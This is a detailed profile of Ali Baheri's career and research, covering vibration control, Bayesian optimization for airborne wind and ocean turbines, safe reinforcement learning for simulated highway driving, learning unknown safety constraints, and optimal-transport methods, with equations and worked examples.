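# Ali Baheri: career and research, from control engineering to safe autonomous systems

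## Education, academic posts, collaborators and funding

Ali Baheri is a mechanical engineer at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), where he is an assistant professor and leads the Safe AI Lab. He works on autonomous machines, mainly cars and aircraft, and on ways to find out how they fail before anyone depends on them. He came to the subject from mechanical engineering rather than computer science. His first papers were about vibration in flexible machines, and his doctorate was about wind and ocean energy.

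Control theory is the mathematics of making a physical system behave as wanted by measuring it and adjusting its inputs, as a thermostat does with a furnace. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A policy installed in a larger machine is one example of a learning-enabled component, a part whose behavior is learned from data rather than programmed by hand. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or destroy property. Most of Baheri's work since 2019 concerns what happens when engineers put learning-enabled components in safety-critical systems. They can read a handwritten controller line by line and often prove things about it, but there is much less to read in a trained policy, so they have to find its faults largely by testing it.

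### Education

The degrees and posts below are those that Baheri lists in his *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to early 2025.

| Years | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | Sharif University of Technology, Tehran | B.S., mechanical engineering (solid design) |
| 2012–2014 | University of Louisiana at Lafayette | M.S., mechanical engineering (systems, dynamics and control) |
| 2015–2018 | University of North Carolina at Charlotte | Ph.D., mechanical engineering (machine learning and control theory) |
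| 2018–2019 | University of Michigan, Ann Arbor | Postdoctoral fellow |
| 2019–2022 | West Virginia University | Assistant professor, research track |
| 2022–2023 | Stanford University | Visiting scholar |
| 2023– | Rochester Institute of Technology | Assistant professor, tenure track |

The list has no entry between 2006 and 2012.

At Lafayette, Baheri worked with Joshua Vaughan, who joined the faculty in August 2012, the year Baheri enrolled. Vaughan had written his doctoral dissertation on mobile cranes, and much of his research concerned how to move a crane or a flexible robot without making its load swing. Vaughan's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists three conference papers with Baheri, given on Awaji Island and in Sapporo in the summer of 2014 and in Chicago in July 2015. All three are about reducing vibration by designing a machine's commands together with its controller or its mechanical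 parts. They are Baheri's only publications from before his doctoral research, and Vaughan is the only coauthor on them, so Vaughan probably supervised his master's work.

Baheri wrote his doctoral dissertation, *Real-Time Control and Optimal Plant Design for Renewable Energy Systems* (2018), under his full name, Khayat Baheri Irani, and Christopher Vermillion directed it. It covers wind turbines that fly on tethers and turbines moored in ocean currents. Both are expensive to experiment on, and the wind or current keeps changing during the experiment. Baheri used Bayesian optimization to look for the best setting in few trials. The method models the results so far and uses the model to choose the most promising setting to try next. Praveen Ramaprabhu, a member of the dissertation committee, also coauthored the work on ocean turbines.

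Vermillion is by far Baheri's most frequent collaborator, with ten joint papers in the CV. They continued to work together after Baheri finished the degree. *Waypoint Optimization Using Bayesian Optimization* (Baheri and Vermillion, 2019) addresses the flight path of a tethered turbine. By then Baheri was in West Virginia and Vermillion had moved to North Carolina State University. The paper discloses that Vermillion advised, and held equity in, two companies in the field, Altaeros and Windlift. Altaeros made the buoyant turbine that Baheri used as a test case in the dissertation.

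### From energy to driving, and from driving to testing

Baheri changed subject when he moved to Michigan in 2018, and his Ford-Michigan Postdoctoral Fellowship largely explains the change. He worked there with Ilya Kolmanovsky and Anouck Girard, professors of aerospace engineering at the university, and with Eric Tseng and Dimitar Filev of the Ford Motor Company. A third Ford researcher, Subramanya Nageshrao, joined them on two of the group's three papers. All three papers were about automated driving and appeared in 2019 and 2020, after Baheri had left Michigan. Two of them added safety mechanisms to reinforcement learning. Baheri gave a talk at Ford in August 2020 and continued the highway driving work alone, in a conference paper that year and a journal article in 2022.

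West Virginia University (WVU) hired Baheri in 2019 on its research track. Such posts at American universities usually depend on grants and do not lead to tenure. He had begun by studying how to train a machine to act safely, and in these years he also studied how an outsider might establish whether it does. His grants reflect this change. The first from this period, for 2020–2021, was for work on decision-making for a Mars rover, while the titles of the next five all contain the word "verification", "validation" or "diagnosis".

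The Federal Aviation Administration funded the largest of these projects, to develop a method of checking aircraft systems with parts that use machine learning. In *WVU engineer earns federal award for safety validation of AI-based avionic systems*, Miller and Uphold reported in September 2021 that Baheri's partners would be Honeywell Aerospace and George Washington University. Peng Wei, an aerospace engineer at George Washington, coauthored the paper on certifying such systems that Baheri presented in 2022. The two also contributed to a larger group's survey of reinforcement learning in aviation, published in 2024.

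A smaller project, for NASA, addressed the same concern in satellites. Baheri worked on it with Piyush Mehta, a colleague in the mechanical and aerospace engineering department. According to WVU (2022), when a component fails on an autonomous satellite, the satellite enters a safe mode, shutting down everything inessential, including the scientific instruments. It then waits while people on the ground diagnose the fault by hand and send commands to restore it, and the mission loses the data the instruments would have gathered in the meantime. The link to the ground adds delays and can also lose data. Satellites already had automatic fault detection on board, but it used fixed rules and thresholds, which catch the faults that designers foresaw and do poorly with new ones.

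Baheri and Mehta wanted a machine-learning program that could diagnose both sorts of fault without help from the ground. They planned to develop it on a NASA simulator for small satellites, where they would look for the most likely faults before any flight. Lunet Yifru, then a master's student, joined the team. WVU expected results soon, but no title in Baheri's publication list up to early 2025 mentions spacecraft. Yifru's two papers with him, from 2023 and 2024, are instead about how a program can learn a policy when the safety rules are not fully specified.

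### The Stanford visit and NSF award 2132060

Baheri was a visiting scholar at the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory for part of 2022 and 2023, according to *Author Biographies*, on the site of the journal publisher MDPI. Mykel Kochenderfer directs the laboratory. Kochenderfer works on decision-making systems for settings such as air traffic control, and earlier worked on aircraft collision avoidance at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, according to *The Evolution of Safety*, a profile from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). The laboratory was a good fit for Baheri, who had an FAA contract to verify aviation software built with machine learning.

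The visit produced Baheri's most substantial collaboration since Vermillion. His CV lists four papers with Kochenderfer, written between 2022 and 2024. Three concern falsification, the search for conditions under which a system breaks a stated safety requirement. The fourth is about optimal transport, the mathematics of the most efficient way to turn one probability distribution into another, and its uses in training several programs at once. The falsification papers also draw on his work at Charlotte. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022)
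 uses the method from his dissertation to search for failures rather than the best altitude, and cites two of his airborne wind papers when introducing the method.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) very probably paid for Baheri's visit to Stanford, though this is inferred. His CV lists an NSF award of about $200,000 for 2022–2024, under a program called RII Track-4, and an NSF EPSCoR Fellowship among the honors for 2022. EPSCoR is a federal scheme for states that win relatively little research money, including West Virginia. The program's call for proposals, NSF's *EPSCoR Research Infrastructure Improvement Track 4*, offers researchers without tenure "extended collaborative visits" to leading research centers. In the 2022 paper, Shahrooei and colleagues thank NSF for award 2132060. The only other NSF grant in the CV is a training grant with a different number, so 2132060 is almost certainly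 the Track-4 award. The award's title refers to safety validation "from Multiple Sources of Information", which matches the paper's method of combining a simulator that needs little computation with one that needs much more. The CV entry doesn't name the host institution, but the program existed to pay for visits, and Stanford is the only visit Baheri lists.

### Rochester: the lab, students and teaching

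Baheri gave a talk at RIT in March 2022. He dates his post there, his first tenure-track position, from 2023, although the falsification paper of December 2022 already carries his RIT address. According to the MDPI biography, the Safe AI Lab works where autonomy, control and machine learning meet. *Safety Validation of Learning-Based Autonomous Systems* (Baheri, 2024) describes his own program more specifically. It is the published abstract of a talk he gave in February 2023, in a series for new faculty at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it he asked how to build trust in learning-based systems for safety-critical uses. His long-term aim was to understand how simulator fidelity, or how closely a simulator reproduces the real system, affects both validating such systems and teaching robots.

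His research group is small. Zahra Shahrooei was at West Virginia when the first falsification paper came out and had moved to RIT by the time of its successor, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024). The CV lists her as a doctoral student from 2023. She and Baheri also wrote a 2024 workshop paper that uses optimal transport in reinforcement learning to steer a program away from risky situations. Joshua Yancosek, a master's student from 2021 to 2024, worked with him on a method for generating counterexamples, which are cases where a system breaks its safety requirement. Chirayu Salgarkar began a doctorate with him in 2024, and the CV lists no joint paper by the two.

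Baheri is the sole author of nine of the 34 journal, conference and workshop papers in the CV. All nine have appeared since 2020, and several are short workshop papers on optimal transport or human feedback.

At West Virginia, Baheri created a graduate course on reinforcement learning and control, which 18 students took in spring 2021, and taught automatic control to undergraduates in two summers. At RIT, he added another graduate course, Understanding Reinforcement Learning, in fall 2024. His RIT directory page lists him as teaching a graduate special-topics course and System Dynamics, a required course in which students model physical systems with differential equations and test the models in the lab. He has also served on NSF panels that review research proposals, including two in 2023 for the agency's program on safe learning-enabled systems.

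His other role at RIT is in AWARE-AI, an NSF-funded graduate training program on AI that senses and responds to people. It brings together students from computing, engineering, mathematics, psychology and imaging science. RIT expects it to train 75 master's and doctoral students, 25 of them with funding. Baheri joined in 2023 as senior personnel and says he co-leads the software track. In a 2026 newsletter, RIT names Reynold Bailey as leader of that track and Cecilia Alm as director of the program. It also lists Salgarkar as a trainee and reports that he was on the team that came second in a research proposal contest at the University of Wisconsin–Madison that March.

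Alm is also a research collaborator. She and Baheri jointly advised two master's students, Aniket Narendra Patil and Kaustubh Gaikwad, in 2023 and 2024. In their one joint paper, from 2023, they use a language model to help a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from each result how well the options perform.

### Funding

The table starts with the grants that Baheri led or won himself and ends with the AWARE-AI grant. A principal investigator is the researcher responsible to the funder for the work.

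| Funder | Project | Years | Amount | Baheri's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Safety verification framework for learning-based aviation systems | 2021–2023 | $400,000 | Lead principal investigator |
| NSF (RII Track-4) | Safety validation of autonomous systems from multiple sources of information | 2022–2024 | about $200,000 | Sole principal investigator |
| NASA (EPSCoR Rapid Response Research) | Fault diagnosis for safety-critical autonomous systems | 2021–2022 | $100,000 | Lead principal investigator |
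| NASA West Virginia Space Grant Consortium | Black-box verification of autonomous systems | 2021–2022 | about $30,000 | Sole principal investigator |
| West Virginia University | Verification of multi-agent planning and control | 2021–2022 | about $25,000 | Sole principal investigator |
| NASA West Virginia Space Grant Consortium | Decision-making for a Mars rover | 2020–2021 | about $23,000 | Sole principal investigator |
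| RIT research office | HARMONY, on representations that work across several domains | 2024 | $5,000 | Sole principal investigator |
| RIT provost | Leadership Opportunity Grant | 2024 | $2,000 | Recipient |
| National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity | Red-teaming and assurance for geometric AI in defense autonomy | announced 2026 | not announced | Recipient |
| NSF (Research Traineeship) | AWARE-AI | 2021–2026 | $2.2 million | Senior personnel |

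The grants Baheri led total about $785,000 up to early 2025, with just over half from the FAA. All but $7,000 is for projects that began by 2022, before the date he gives for his start at RIT. He shared some of this funding, since the FAA project had two outside partners and the NASA fault-diagnosis project was joint with Mehta.

NSF awarded the AWARE-AI grant to RIT in 2021, when Baheri was still in West Virginia. RIT pictured nine faculty members from five of its colleges whom it credited with bringing about the program, including Alm and Bailey but not Baheri. The university put the grant at nearly $2 million, while his CV lists it as $2.2 million. The grant is for training graduate students across the university, and adding it to his own grants would make his research funding look nearly four times as large as it was.

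Baheri's newest grant appears, judging by its source, to be his first sizable outside project at RIT, though the university did not disclose the amount. RIT announced it on September 2, 2026, in *Baheri awarded grant for safety of symmetry-aware AI systems*. A National Security Agency cybersecurity program funds the project, which concerns autonomous systems for defense. His earlier outside funders were civilian agencies concerned with aviation, space and basic research. Baheri is now also an affiliate of RIT's Global Cybersecurity Institute.

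## Optimizing costly systems: vibration control, airborne wind and ocean turbines

The papers from Baheri's master's years are about flexible machines, which keep vibrating after a move ends. Singh and Singhose (2002), in *Tutorial on Input Shaping/Time Delay Control of Maneuvering Flexible Structures*, attribute this vibration to the demand for speed. Engineers make a structure lighter so it can move faster, and the lighter structure vibrates at lower frequencies.

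### Input shaping

Input shaping replaces a command with several scaled and delayed copies of it, timed so that the vibrations they cause cancel. Suppose a crane's load swings once every six seconds and the operator wants the trolley at full speed. Going to half speed at once starts a swing. Adding the other half three seconds later, half a period on, starts an equal and opposite swing, and the load then hangs still. In general, if the copies have sizes A₁, A₂, … and start at times t₁, t₂, …, and the load swings without damping at frequency ω, the swings cancel when

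Σ Aᵢ cos(ωtᵢ) = 0 and Σ Aᵢ sin(ωtᵢ) = 0.

The sizes must also add up to 1, so that the machine still ends up where the operator wanted it.

A unity-magnitude shaper uses only the sizes +1 and −1. The trolley in the example would go to full speed, stop after one second and return to full speed after two. That satisfies the same equations and takes two seconds instead of three.

Shaping changes only the command, so the machine needs feedback to counter a gust that pushes the load. Newman and Vaughan (2018) argue in *Concurrent Design of Linear Control with Input Shaping* that designing the shaper and the feedback together improves performance. The feedback settings change how fast the machine oscillates and how quickly the oscillation dies out, and the shaper's timing depends on both. If an engineer tunes the feedback first, it has to suppress all the vibration by itself, which usually slows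 the machine down. An engineer who designs both together can choose quicker, springier feedback because the shaper handles the vibration caused by commands.

In *Concurrent design of unity-magnitude input shapers and proportional-derivative feedback controllers*, Baheri and Vaughan (2015) designed the input shaper together with feedback that responds to the position error and its rate of change. They limited overshoot, leftover vibration and peak force, and compared the result with a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that minimizes a weighted sum of error and effort. Their design responded faster, but the regulator rejected disturbances better. One would expect this trade-off, since springier feedback provides less damping against disturbances.

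In an earlier paper, *Concurrent Command and Mechanical System Design to Limit Transient and Residual Vibration*, Baheri and Vaughan (2014) chose the command and the machine's physical parameters together to limit vibration both during and after the move. Allowing less deflection required a longer command with more impulses.

### Choosing an altitude in unknown wind

Baheri had equations for the machine in his vibration papers, but his doctoral problem had no equation for the most important quantity, the wind. The Altaeros turbine sits inside a buoyant shell on tethers, and winches can raise or lower it. Wind is usually stronger higher up, but in the radar measurements Baheri used from Cape Henlopen, Delaware, the best altitude changed during the day and the wind often weakened above it.

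The strongest wind is not always the best, either. Baheri's dissertation gives the net power as

P = c₁ min(V, Vᵣ)³ − c₂V² − c₃V²|ż|

where V is the wind speed, Vᵣ the speed at which the turbine reaches full output (12 meters per second) and ż the rate of climb or descent. The first term is the turbine's output. The second is the power the winches use to hold it steady in turbulence, and the third is the cost of changing altitude. With the dissertation's coefficients, a turbine that stays put nets about 87 kW in a wind of 12 meters per second and only 64 kW in a wind of 20.

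An operator could buy an instrument that measures the wind at every height, but Baheri estimated that a laser-based one would cost $830,000 over 20 years. The turbine's own wind gauge is far cheaper but measures the wind only at the turbine's current height. To measure it at another altitude, the turbine has to move there, which uses energy and may mean spending time in poor wind. Some earlier controllers assumed that wind speed rises smoothly with height, while others moved toward the nearest local optimum and could get stuck there. A predictive controller that Baheri had developed with Vermillion's group avoided both problems but needed a lot of wind data in advance.

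### Bayesian optimization, step by step

Bayesian optimization suits this problem because each trial is expensive and computation is cheap. Its model of the results is a Gaussian process, which treats the power at any set of altitudes as jointly normally distributed. A function called the kernel determines how closely the powers at two altitudes z and z′ are correlated. Baheri used the squared exponential kernel,

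k(z, z′) = s² exp(−(z − z′)² / 2ℓ²)

under which nearby altitudes have similar power and the resemblance fades over a distance set by ℓ. Let **y** be the powers measured so far, relative to their average, **K** the matrix of kernel values between the altitudes already tried, **k** the kernel values between those altitudes and a new one, and n² the variance of the measurement noise. The prediction for the new altitude then has mean and variance

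μ(z) = **k**ᵀ(**K** + n²**I**)⁻¹**y**

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + n²**I**)⁻¹**k**

with the average added back to μ. The mean is a weighted sum of past results, and the uncertainty σ is small near altitudes the turbine has visited and large far from them.

An acquisition function turns these two numbers into a score for each candidate. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, b, counting a worse result as zero because the turbine can always go back. It has a closed form:

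EI(z) = (μ(z) − b) Φ(Z) + σ(z) φ(Z), where Z = (μ(z) − b) / σ(z)

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and φ is its density. EI is zero when σ is zero. The first term is larger where the model predicts high power, and the second where the prediction is more uncertain.

A small example, with invented numbers, shows the effect. A turbine has made 40 kW at 300 meters and 60 kW at 900 meters. Take ℓ as 400 meters, s as 15 kW, an average of 50 kW and no measurement noise. For three untried altitudes the formulas give, in rounded figures:

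| Altitude | Predicted power μ | Uncertainty σ | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 50 kW | 6 kW | 0.1 kW |
| 1,000 m | 61 kW | 3 kW | 1.8 kW |
| 1,400 m | 56 kW | 13 kW | 3.4 kW |

The model predicts the most power at 1,000 meters. The turbine goes to 1,400 meters instead, because the prediction there is lower but less certain, which leaves more room for the output to exceed it. If the turbine generates only 48 kW there, that result lowers the predictions nearby and removes most of their uncertainty, so the next trial is at about 1,000 meters.

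The wind changes over time, so an old measurement should count for less than a fresh one. In *Context-Dependent Bayesian Optimization in Real-Time Optimal Control* (2017), Baheri and Vermillion treated time as a "context", a variable that affects the result but that the controller cannot choose. They added a kernel over time to the one over altitude. This is crude, because a change in time then raises or lowers the predicted power at every altitude by the same amount, so the model cannot represent a best altitude that drifts. Multiplying the kernels would have allowed for that. The method still adapts in practice because it refits the model to new measurements at every step.

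### Results for the wind turbine

Baheri published the altitude study in *Control Engineering Practice* in 2017, with Shamir Bin-Karim, Alireza Bafandeh and Vermillion. They simulated a turbine flying in the recorded Delaware wind, with a new altitude chosen every 30 minutes. The dissertation reports the net energy for ten randomly chosen weeks. Bayesian optimization averaged 9,482 kWh a week, against 7,117 for a turbine fixed at 146 meters, about the height of the tallest towers, and 8,698 for one fixed at the maximum of 1,528 meters. A turbine fixed at 1,233 meters, the best fixed altitude over the whole period, averaged 9,198 kWh, but no operator could have known that altitude beforehand.

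The gain over that last turbine is about 3 percent. Bayesian optimization did better in seven of the ten weeks, but two of those weeks account for three quarters of the total advantage. According to the dissertation, airborne turbines typically fly up to about 600 meters. The simulated one could go more than twice as high, so the results don't show how much the method would gain under a 600-meter ceiling.

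In some of the runs, the turbine made very large jumps in altitude. When Baheri limited how far it could move in one step, it still beat the fixed altitudes in the week he examined, but produced less energy than with free movement. A later paper by other researchers, *Movement Penalized Bayesian Optimization with Application to Wind Energy Systems* (2022), follows Baheri's set-up and power formula, but its objective also counts the energy lost in moving between altitudes. It uses 2016 wind data from a site off western Ireland, among others.

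### Arranging turbines in an ocean current

A turbine in an ocean current slows the water behind it. Because power varies with the cube of the flow speed, another turbine in that wake loses a good deal of power. Tethered turbines can move out of the wake by letting out line or using rudders and elevators. Choosing their positions is difficult because 100 turbines have 300 coordinates to set.

Baheri, Ramaprabhu and Vermillion (2018), in *Iterative 3D layout optimization and parametric trade study*, reduced the array's layout to a few parameters, and larger arrays need no more of them. The dissertation's version has three, each the fraction of the normal spacing by which successive rows, columns or layers shift relative to one another. Bayesian optimization then searches over these three parameters.

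They tested this with a simple wake model in a block of water 400 meters long, 400 wide and 200 deep, with a uniform current of one meter per second. For 100 turbines, the optimized layout produced 442 kW, the maximum possible if no turbine stood in another's wake, while a rectangular grid produced 325 kW. With up to 800 turbines, the optimized layout produced 3,290 kW and the grid 1,350 kW, out of a possible 3,470 kW. The search took about 30 trials, whereas a wind-farm study Baheri cites needed 61,802 simulations to place 47 turbines in two dimensions.

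The method's closeness to the ceiling is a stronger result than its improvement over the grid. A grid lined up with the current puts turbines directly behind one another, so any sensible staggered layout would do better. The wake model also leaves out how turbulence breaks up a wake.

Baheri tested much less thoroughly the claim that the array could rearrange itself as the current changes. He ran a fuller simulation that modeled each turbine's motion and used real Gulf Stream measurements, but only for up to 32 turbines and six hours. The Gulf Stream commonly takes three to eight days to change, so six hours is too short to show whether the array can keep up. He left longer runs to future work.

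### Designing the turbine and its controller together

In the third study, *Combined Plant and Controller Design Using Batch Bayesian Optimization*, Baheri and Vermillion (2019) returned to the vibration papers' question of whether to design a machine and its controller one after the other or together. They varied the area of the Altaeros turbine's horizontal stabilizer, the position of its center of mass and the pitch angle at which the controller holds the turbine. The objective this time was steady flight over a small area of ground and did not include energy.

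They used two loops because the controller can change the turbine's pitch angle in flight, but changing the stabilizer requires stopping to rebuild. The outer loop uses Bayesian optimization to propose a physical design. The inner loop uses it to find the best pitch angle for that design, then returns the score to the outer loop. The outer loop can propose several designs at once. After choosing the first, it lowers the acquisition function in the surrounding region so that the next choice falls elsewhere. On a numerical model of the turbine, the method converged faster than an earlier method from Vermillion's group, which spread out its trial designs to gain as much information as possible, even about poor designs.

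Baheri and Vermillion then estimated what the search would cost with 3D-printed models in the university's water channel, which they hoped to use later. The totals in the table are theirs, and the other columns are calculated from their cost formula, which includes a five-day wait for the channel in each round, at $1,200 a day.

| Designs per round | Rounds | Designs tested | Estimated cost | Cost without the wait |
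|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | $54,293 | $6,293 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | $49,200 | $13,200 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | $44,533 | $14,533 |

Baheri and Vermillion concluded that larger batches of designs are cheaper, and under their assumptions batches of four save 18 percent. The whole saving comes from waiting for the channel fewer times. A laboratory with its own channel and no queue would pay more than twice as much for batches of four as for single designs.

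### From energy to safety testing

Baheri continued to work with Bayesian optimization after he left energy research. His CV lists a 2018 summer fellowship from SigOpt, a company that sold optimization software, and a 2022 paper with colleagues at West Virginia on using the method to control groups of robots. With little change, the method can also search for a system's failures, by minimizing its margin of safety instead of maximizing its energy output.

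He also continued to work in simulation. None of the three energy studies used hardware. The ocean study had a quick simulator that moved turbines instantly and a slower one that modeled their motion, and he ran them separately. A later paper, *Exploring the role of simulator fidelity in the safety validation* (Baheri, 2023), is about the choice of simulator for safety-critical systems with learning-enabled components.

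## Safe reinforcement learning: highway driving, unknown rules and risk

A program that learns to drive by trial and error has to make mistakes, and some of them are crashes. Training in a simulator avoids the damage, but the program may still learn to drive dangerously, because it learns to maximize its reward and a reward for good performance may not penalize danger.

Baheri's main highway study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019), used a reward that scored a simulated car at each moment on its speed, lane position and distance from the car ahead. Each score ranged from −1 to 0, with 0 the best. None of these scores covered crashes. Because a crash ended the run and no more negative scores were added, a program trained on the scores alone could in principle get a higher total by crashing early than by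 driving badly to the end.

The car learned by a form of Q-learning. For each situation s and action a, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After each action it adjusts the estimate toward what happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new situation, α the size of the adjustment and γ the discount on later rewards. The maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The program takes the action with the highest Q, apart from some random trials during training. A small problem needs only a table of Q values, but the highway car used a neural network to estimate them.

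### Highway driving

The simulated road had three lanes, with up to six other cars around the learning car. The network received 20 numbers about the car and its neighbors and chose among eight actions, such as braking or changing lanes. The other cars had random top speeds and sometimes changed lanes at random. The simulation modeled every car as a point, which leaves out tire grip and most of the mechanics of steering.

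The group added two safety modules. The handcrafted module checks each action before the car takes it, and requires

d − T v > d_min

where d is the gap to another car, v the speed at which the gap is closing, T a minimum time to collision and d_min a minimum gap. Suppose T is 2 seconds and d_min is 5 meters. A gap of 30 meters passes if it is closing at 10 meters per second, since 10 meters would remain, but fails at 13, which would leave only 4. When an action fails, the module replaces it with hard braking, braking or holding speed, depending on how soon a collision would come. The program also records the rejected action with a large negative reward, so it can learn from the mistake without a crash.

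The learned module predicts traffic further ahead, several steps into the future. It is a recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences, and the group trained it on driving records from an earlier policy. If any predicted state breaks the gap rule, the program gives the action a large negative reward. The module affects the choice of action only by lowering Q for actions that tend to lead to trouble, and it never overrides the car. The program stores safe and dangerous experiences separately and draws equally from both, so dangerous experiences make up half of the training samples however rare they are.

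After 3,500 training episodes, the policy with both modules earned more reward than the policy with the handcrafted rule alone. It also had fewer collisions in 3,000 test runs, though both policies had more collisions in heavier traffic. Baheri and colleagues called the reduction significant but showed it only in a bar chart, without giving the counts. They did not include the policy with no safety module in the collision test, so the result does not show how much the handcrafted rule contributed. They judged that the car was not ready, because in such applications "even a single collision is not acceptable".

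The predictor's weakness is that it learned from the earlier policy's driving. A new policy drives differently and may reach situations missing from those records, so the group proposed retraining the predictor as the car learned. Baheri's follow-up, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Density Network* (2020), used a network that gives probabilities for several possible outcomes instead of a single forecast. This suits traffic, where the car ahead may move left or right, and the average of the two, straight on, may be the least likely outcome. Researchers elsewhere are still working on the problem, for instance in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026).

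### Learning an unknown safety limit

Engineers had to choose the numbers in the highway rule beforehand. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, took up the case where nobody knows the right numbers. They wrote their rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. One of the rules is

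G ¬(u > u_max)

where G means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the speed u must never exceed u_max. They left u_max blank for the program to fill in. Once it has a value, the rule gives every run a margin of safety, in this case the limit minus the highest speed reached. With a limit of 3.2, a run that peaks at 3.0 has a margin of 0.2 and one that peaks at 3.5 has a margin of −0.3. A negative margin means that the run broke the rule.

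The method has two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop fills in the blanks. It starts from ten runs that an expert has labeled safe and ten labeled unsafe, and uses Bayesian optimization to find the values that minimize

½ (share of safe runs that the rule rejects + share of unsafe runs that it accepts).

The inner loop then trains a policy under that rule. The program receives a penalty for each moment it breaks the rule, and the penalty rises for as long as violations continue. After training, the program makes 50 runs with the new policy, and the expert labels each one. The outer loop then fills in the blanks again using the larger set of examples. The process stops when the expert labels enough of the runs safe. Yifru and Baheri set this threshold at 90 percent for two of their tasks and 75 percent for the hardest.

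They tested the method on three simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a public benchmark. In the first, a robot circles between two boundaries. In the second, it travels to a series of goals among eight round hazards, and in the third, a running figure has a speed limit. The table compares results with the learned rule, with no rule, and with the true rule supplied in advance. The values are averages per episode over three training runs.

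| Task | Blanks | No rule: reward | No rule: violations | True rule: reward | True rule: violations | Learned rule: reward | Learned rule: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | 2 | 111.3 | 390.3 | 54.9 | 1.4 | 57.0 | 8.4 |
| Reaching goals | 16 | 28.2 | 48.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 24.3 |
| Running | 1 | 10,371 | 957.6 | 2,676 | 1.7 | 2,115 | 0.6 |

On the circling and running tasks, the learned rule removed about 98 percent or more of the violations. The reward fell by about half in one task and by four fifths in the other, but it fell nearly as much under the true rule. Yifru and Baheri wrote that their method closely mirrors the ideal case of knowing the true rule, but this does not hold for the goal task, where violations only halved and remained five times as frequent as under the true rule. The reason can be seen in one of the eight hazards, whose center the learned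 rule put 0.6 units from its true position. Each hazard has a radius of 0.4, so the learned circle covered only about a seventh of the real one.

The loops should correct a loose rule more readily than a strict one. If a limit is too loose, the policy strays past the true limit and the expert labels those runs unsafe, but if it is too strict, the policy stays well inside and few runs show that it could have gone further. The circling task fits this pattern. The true boundaries were at −1.20 and 1.00, and the program placed them at −0.93 and 1.06. Its error was about four times as large at the first boundary, which was too strict, as at the second, which was too loose.

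The method still needs people to supply the first 20 examples and the form of the rule, which for the goal task includes the number and size of the hazards. The three tasks then took an average of 9, 17 and 6 rounds, or about 450, 850 and 300 further labels. In the experiments, a program that knew the true rule did the labeling, so the labels were never wrong. An expert judging 850 runs would make some mistakes, and the experiments did not test the effect of such mistakes. Yifru and Baheri also say that the method does not guarantee a safe policy.

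Stronger results are possible when the limits are known. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reported no violations on Safety Gymnasium tasks, even during training. Its filter overrides unsafe actions, as Baheri's handcrafted highway rule does, and the final policies performed at least as well as unfiltered ones. But a filter needs a way to identify unsafe actions, and Yifru and Baheri's program has to learn which actions are unsafe.

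Baheri looked for a guarantee in a simpler setting, the bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options. *Hierarchical Upper Confidence Bounds for Constrained Online Learning* (Baheri, 2024) considers choices made in layers, each with its own constraint. For example, a car decides to change lanes and then picks a speed and a path. The paper is purely theoretical, and one of its theorems states that the program will very probably satisfy every constraint.

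The proof does not establish this. The algorithm accepts an option if the lowest plausible cost is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.4 and the algorithm estimates a cost of 0.5, give or take 0.2. It may take the option because the cost could be as low as 0.3, but it could also be as high as 0.7. A guarantee would require the highest plausible cost to be within the limit, which would make the algorithm much more cautious early on, when it knows little.

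### Optimal transport and the Wasserstein distance

Since 2023 Baheri has also tried to make programs cautious using optimal transport. Its central quantity is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. For example, a robot on a row of three cells spends half its time in cell 1 and half in cell 3, which is next to a drop. Its designer would prefer it to split its time equally between cells 1 and 2. Moving a probability of 0.5 from cell 3 to cell 2, a distance of one cell, takes the least work, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Moving the half in cell 3 to cell 1 and the half in cell 1 to cell 2 would produce the same distribution, but the work would be 1.5.

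In general, let T_ij be the probability moved from cell i to cell j and d_ij the distance between them. The Wasserstein distance of order p is

W_p = (min Σ T_ij d_ij^p)^(1/p)

where the minimum is over all plans T that turn the first distribution into the second. The example uses p = 1. A larger p makes long moves relatively more expensive.

In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from the University of Warwick, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) explain why the idea appeals to researchers. More common measures compare two distributions point by point and can become uninformative or undefined when the distributions hardly overlap, but the Wasserstein distance still indicates how far apart they are. A program that has visited only dangerous places can therefore learn which way to go.

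### Steering a program away from risky states

Shahrooei and Baheri (2024), in *Optimal Transport-Assisted Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning*, applied this to a grid of 15 by 15 cells with obstacles. They gave each cell a safety value of 1, less 0.3 for every border or obstacle next to it, and took the result as a map of where the program should spend its time. After each episode, the algorithm works out where the current policy would spend its time and finds the cheapest plan T* for turning that distribution into the preferred one. It then adds a bonus inside the brackets of the Q-learning update:

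β T*(s, s′) ‖s − s′‖²

A move from s to s′ earns the bonus if the plan also shifts probability from s to s′, and β sets the bonus's weight relative to the ordinary reward. This rewards the program for moving from cells it visits too often toward safer ones.

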